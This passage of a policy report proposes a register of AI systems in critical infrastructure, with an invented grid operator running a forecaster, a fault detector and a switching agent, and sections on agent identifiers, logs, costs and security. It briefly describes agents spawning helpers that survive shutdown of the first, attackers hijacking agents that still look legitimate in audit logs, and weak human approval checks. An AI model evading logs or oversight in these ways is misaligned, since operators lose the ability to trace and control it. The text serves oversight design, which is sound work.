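The deployment is the most useful unit to register because each operator decides what the detector is for, whether staff can overrule it and what happens if it fails. Two buyers of the same product may decide differently. The entry can give a product code and list the substations that use the product. Operators would still divide their systems in different ways, as German trading firms did with their algorithms, but this does less harm if supervisors search the register rather than compare totals.

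A register of every program with a trained component would include many irrelevant ones, such as spelling checkers. Supervisors could exclude these with a test based on the physical effect of an error, which would leave less room for argument than asking whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. For example, operators could register a system if a wrong output could cut off 50,000 customers for an hour, assuming that staff acted on it. American electricity companies already use that measure when they report blackouts. The test would cover some forecasts that NERC's 15-minute limit and the EU's draft guidelines leave out. However, engineers would have to guess how far an error could spread, and many small systems with the same flaw could each fall below the threshold.

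For updates, McKernon and colleagues would let developers group similar models into a family, much as American drug regulators accept one registration for a medicine that comes in several strengths. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the most capable member of the family by, say, 20 percent in size, training data or computing power. Otherwise, the developer would usually report only the version's name. Every member would have to meet the requirements for the most capable one, to discourage developers from putting all their models into one family. Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

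A change in size is a poor trigger for updating a system's entry in an infrastructure register, because a fault detector can stay the same size and become less accurate, or gain the power to disconnect a line. A supervisor needs to know within days when a system gets a new purpose, supplier or underlying model, and above all when a system that used to advise staff starts operating equipment. Reporting every nightly retraining would swamp the register, as it could India's, so the operator could log retraining privately and confirm the entry twice a year, provided the system stays within limits set out in the entry.

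### Who files, who reads and who checks

A supplier knows which model its product contains, and an operator knows where the product runs and what it controls, so each could file its own part of the record. The supplier would register the product once, and each operator would quote the product's registration number in its own entry. If operators could buy only registered products, suppliers would have the same commercial reason to file that Hadfield and colleagues wanted to give AI developers. An operator that builds a system itself, or downloads a free model, would have to file both parts.

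Hadfield and her co-authors wanted developers to file confidentially, to protect trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues would add a public search page that shows only whether a developer has registered a model. The same split between public and confidential information would suit infrastructure. A waterworks could look up a product before buying it, but only supervisors could see who was running it.

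Operators may leave systems out, as many government agencies have done. The easiest check is to compare operators' entries with suppliers' customer lists, which a supervisor can do without visiting anyone, but those lists don't include systems that operators built themselves. If commands carry an identifier, the supervisor can find those systems by searching logs for identifiers that aren't in the register. Inspections are slower, but they can show how much is missing overall.

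Suppose inspectors pick ten AI systems at each of 20 operators, working from purchase records and software lists instead of the register. If 140 of those 200 systems are in the register, it covers about 70 percent of the systems in use. If the register has 12,000 entries, the estimated total is about 17,000 systems. The true number would probably be higher, because a system that an operator forgot to register may be missing from the operator's other records too.

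### A grid operator with three AI systems

An invented grid operator might file these entries:

| Field | G-01 | G-02 | G-03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Forecasting model | Fault detector | AI agent in the control room |
| Purpose | Predicts demand for the next two days | Spots failing equipment from sensor readings | Plans how to route power |
| Power to act | None | Raises alarms | Switches 40 listed lines; staff approve anything else |
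| Supplier and product | Built in-house | Supplier S, detector 3.1 | Supplier T, agent 2.0 |
| Underlying model | Own model, retrained nightly | L-5, from developer L | M-9, from developer M |
| Uses output from | None | None | G-01 and G-02 |
| Sites | Control centre | 50 substations | Control centre |
| If it fails | Staff use last year's demand | Staff inspect equipment more often | Staff plan and switch by hand |
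| Person responsible | Head of planning | Head of maintenance | Shift manager |

On 1 June, supplier S replaces model L-5 with L-6 to save money. It keeps the version number 3.1 and tells nobody. The register's entry for the fault detector is now wrong, although the operator has followed every rule.

Suppose the detector used to catch 95 percent of faults and now catches 90 percent. An operator with 200 faults a year can expect 20 missed faults instead of ten, or fewer than two a month instead of about one. Staff could easily mistake the increase for bad luck until winter. The agent has not changed, but it relies on the detector's alarms and may now route power through equipment that is about to fail.

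A duty on S to report new models would let the register's software alert all 12 operators, but the alert would depend on S being honest or at least organised. The operator could detect a new model itself by running the detector every night on 500 old recordings for which it knows the right answers. The score would drop from about 475 to about 450 on the first night after the change. The register would then show the operator's supervisor which 11 other companies should run the same test.

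### Identifying AI agents

The entry for the control-room agent shows a supervisor that the agent exists, but not which of the day's switching commands it issued. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to find out. The first is an agent identifier, a label on an agent's output. It may show only that an agent was involved, like the flag on American futures orders, or it may identify a particular agent, as a German tag identifies an algorithm. The label can link to an "agent card", which lists the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, and the companies and users responsible for it. The second is real-time monitoring, which looks for forbidden or unusual actions as they happen. The third is activity logs, which keep a record for investigators.

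Chan and colleagues give several reasons why agents need more of this than other AI. An agent can take many consequential actions before anyone notices. It can also start other agents that someone shutting down the first may not know about. Agents built on the same model may fail in the same way. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the company running an agent and the companies whose tools it uses keep logs. On the grid, supplier T's log might show why the agent chose to switch a line, and the control system's log would show when the line switched. Investigators could compare the two logs, as they can with two brokers' reports of the same order.

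They do not recommend immediate adoption, partly because logs of an agent's actions can reveal a great deal about its user. This is less of a problem for an agent at a substation than for one that reads someone's e-mail, although a control room's logs would also show how its staff behave. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) goes a little further and urges governments to support standards for identifiers that show which developer is accountable.

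Official work on agents' identities is at an early stage. The US standards agency, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST paper from the same month, asked what an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last for a single task or permanently, and how to make logs tamper-proof. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November talk, reported that NIST received over 600 responses and described the demonstration project as still planned. NIST continued its series on the subject in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

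NIST's project suits a control room fairly well, because it focuses on agents inside organisations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources. But its main product will be a voluntary practice guide. The US government had no unified identity system for agents in August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), and the intelligence community's chief information officer, Doug Cossa, planned trials for the autumn.

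Many users share their own passwords with agents. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that this creates gaps in accountability. In the example, the log would show that the shift manager switched a line, even though the agent did it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, tied to the person or system operating it. It also warns that agents running on individual employees' computers are hard to list centrally, so an operator might not know about all of its agents.

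An identifier also can't show whether an attacker is controlling the agent. IDMWORKS cites NIST research from January 2025 in which new kinds of attack on agents succeeded 81 percent of the time. The trade site Enterprise Security Tech describes how an agent under an attacker's control can approve payments while looking legitimate in audit logs. An attacker could issue switching commands in the same way, and they would all carry the correct identifier.

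In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which gives guidance on AI agents to operators of critical infrastructure, among others. In announcing it, CISA (2026) noted that organisations were increasingly adding agents to mission-critical environments. The agencies advise against giving agents broad access to critical systems and would ideally limit them to low-risk tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. An agent that can switch 40 power lines hardly fits that advice. Without a register, supervisors would have to ask every operator to find out which ones were ignoring the advice.

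### What supervisors could do with the register

Suppose developer L finds that L-6 misreads sensors in very cold weather. L sells the model to S and two other suppliers but doesn't know who buys their products. A supervisor could search the register for every product that contains L-6, then for every deployment of those products. If there are 31 deployments and the register covers 70 percent, the search would find about 22 of them in minutes. The suppliers' customer lists could identify most of the rest within days. A free model that anyone can download has no customer list, so the register might be the only way to find its users. A search like this is probably the best reason to have a register, because it needs only a few fields and the results show the supervisor whom to warn.

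The same search could reveal shared dependence before anything goes wrong, as the EU's supplier register does for cloud services. The search would be most useful if supervisors in different sectors used the same codes, because a grid supervisor might see L-6 at four companies and a water supervisor might see it at three, without either knowing about the other's companies.

But a long list of users does not by itself show how bad a failure would be. Seven companies that could switch to manual control within minutes may be safer than one that couldn't, so the supervisor would also need the row on what happens if a system fails. Models from different developers can also make the same mistake if they were trained on similar data, and the register would show them as independent. It would also miss physical connections, such as a waterworks that uses no AI but would lose its pumps if the grid operator's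 agent caused a blackout.

After an incident, investigators would mostly use the register to find out where to look. Suppose a transformer fails on 9 January and 200,000 customers lose power. Investigators could see from the entries that the agent relied on the fault detector, and perhaps that the detector's model had changed in June. They would need logs to learn that the agent sent extra power through the transformer after the detector raised no alarm.

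Agents may be easier to investigate than people in one respect. As *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes, developers can design agents to record their own actions in detail, although people still can't fully see how agents reach decisions. The records need not be expensive. An agent that took 10,000 actions a day would produce 3.65 million records a year, which would cost less than $4 at the Consolidated Audit Trail's 2026 rate. An agent's records are much longer than the record of a stock order, but even at a thousand times that rate, the year's records would cost less than $4,000.

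The investigators would still have to find out why the detector missed the fault. They could replay the sensor readings through both L-5 and L-6, but only if somebody had kept L-5. The CFTC's abandoned plan for trading code would have required firms to keep old versions for five years, and an infrastructure register would need a similar rule for models. It would also have to require operators to keep logs for longer than six months, the EU AI Act's usual minimum, because by 9 January the operator could already have deleted the logs from the night of the change.

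### Burden, security and false assurance

Operators would first object to the work involved. By the SEC's estimates, reporting a system failure takes 60 hours and costs about $23,000, or roughly $380 an hour. At that rate, if 300 large operators each filed 40 entries and each entry took six hours, the first year would cost about $28 million, or $92,000 per operator. Confirming every entry twice a year, at half an hour each time, would cost each operator about $15,000 a year. Those amounts are small for a large utility, but the hours are guesses. They also leave out the search for AI inside products the operator bought years ago, which could take longer than filling in the forms.

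The burden would be less reasonable for small operators. If each of America's roughly 50,000 community water systems filed just one entry, the total cost would be about $115 million, most of it for systems that serve few people. It would be better to start with the large operators and have suppliers list their small customers. McKernon and colleagues also worry that detailed reporting could overwhelm the agency that runs the register. It would be wise to leave out any field that nobody plans to search.

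An attacker could also use a list of the AI in every power company to find substations exposed to a flaw in L-6. Hadfield and her co-authors wanted their registry to be highly secure, but governments have lost sensitive files before. A safer design would limit what a thief could learn. The central database could identify operators by code, the sector supervisors could hold the names, and the operators could keep the lists of sites. Chan and colleagues similarly propose giving each reader only the detail and number of records needed for a legitimate task. Splitting the information this way would slow emergency searches a little, because the supervisor would have to ask operators for locations. It would also protect very little in a country with only one grid operator, since the code could only refer to that company.

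A subtler risk is that people will mistake registration for approval. McKernon and colleagues decided against including safety standards in their registry because tests for advanced AI were still immature. Yet they also suggested a stamp that developers could display, similar to the padlock that web browsers have shown for sites with a security certificate. That precedent is worrying because fraudulent websites can have the padlock too. Instead of using a stamp, an infrastructure register could show when someone outside the company last tested the system, or state that no one has.

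An entry can also be true but misleading. According to the agent's entry, staff approve everything beyond the 40 listed lines. If the agent requests approval 120 times in an eight-hour shift, staff must decide on a request every four minutes. NIST warns that people who see too many such requests start to click "allow" without thinking. A supervisor would learn more from the number of requests that staff refused. If staff had approved all of the last 10,000, they might not really be checking them.

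Some systems change too quickly for a register to list every agent. NIST notes that companies commonly use agents that exist only briefly, and the control-room agent might start 30 helpers to compare switching plans and close them an hour later. Registering each helper would be pointless. Instead, the register could list the permanent agent and the limits on what it and its helpers may do, and the logs could record each helper under a temporary identifier that includes the permanent agent's. Supervisors would then know the limits in advance and could look up the details after an accident.

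### Whether incident reports or inspections would do better

Incident reports cost nothing until something goes wrong, and they cover real failures rather than possible ones. If a government could afford only one measure, they would be a strong candidate. But like today's blackout reports, they can omit the AI's part in a failure. The operator in the example might report only a broken transformer. Even a good report on one blackout would not identify the other companies using the same model.

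Financial rules have also tended to follow failures. Dan Berkovitz, the former CFTC commissioner, told a 2025 forum that major American laws on financial markets had followed crises because political will was hard to find beforehand, according to Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI*. Azzutti compared the dates of trading technologies and European rules and found that the rules consistently came later. Stock markets recovered from the Flash Crash within the hour, but a city that loses its water or heating in winter may not recover so easily.

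Inspection on demand is better than a register for judging a system's condition, because an inspector can test the fault detector, read the agent's logs and ask staff what they do when the detector and the agent disagree. But inspectors can visit only a few operators a year, and without a register they have to choose them by size, by rumour or after an accident. With a register, they could start with operators that had just let an agent control equipment, or with those that had left the field for the underlying model blank.

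*The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, recommends combining rules that apply before a system causes harm with rules that apply afterwards, because the risks of AI trading arise at different points from design to use. The same reasoning applies to infrastructure. Supervisors would use a short register to decide where to inspect, and would find mistakes in the register through inspections and incident reports.

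Supervisors could automate some of the checking. At the same forum as Berkovitz, Kristin Johnson, another former CFTC commissioner, raised the idea of regulators using AI to oversee AI. A program could compare the register with suppliers' customer lists and operators' logs every night and flag the differences for an inspector. It would find many careless omissions, but it would miss a system that appears in none of those records.
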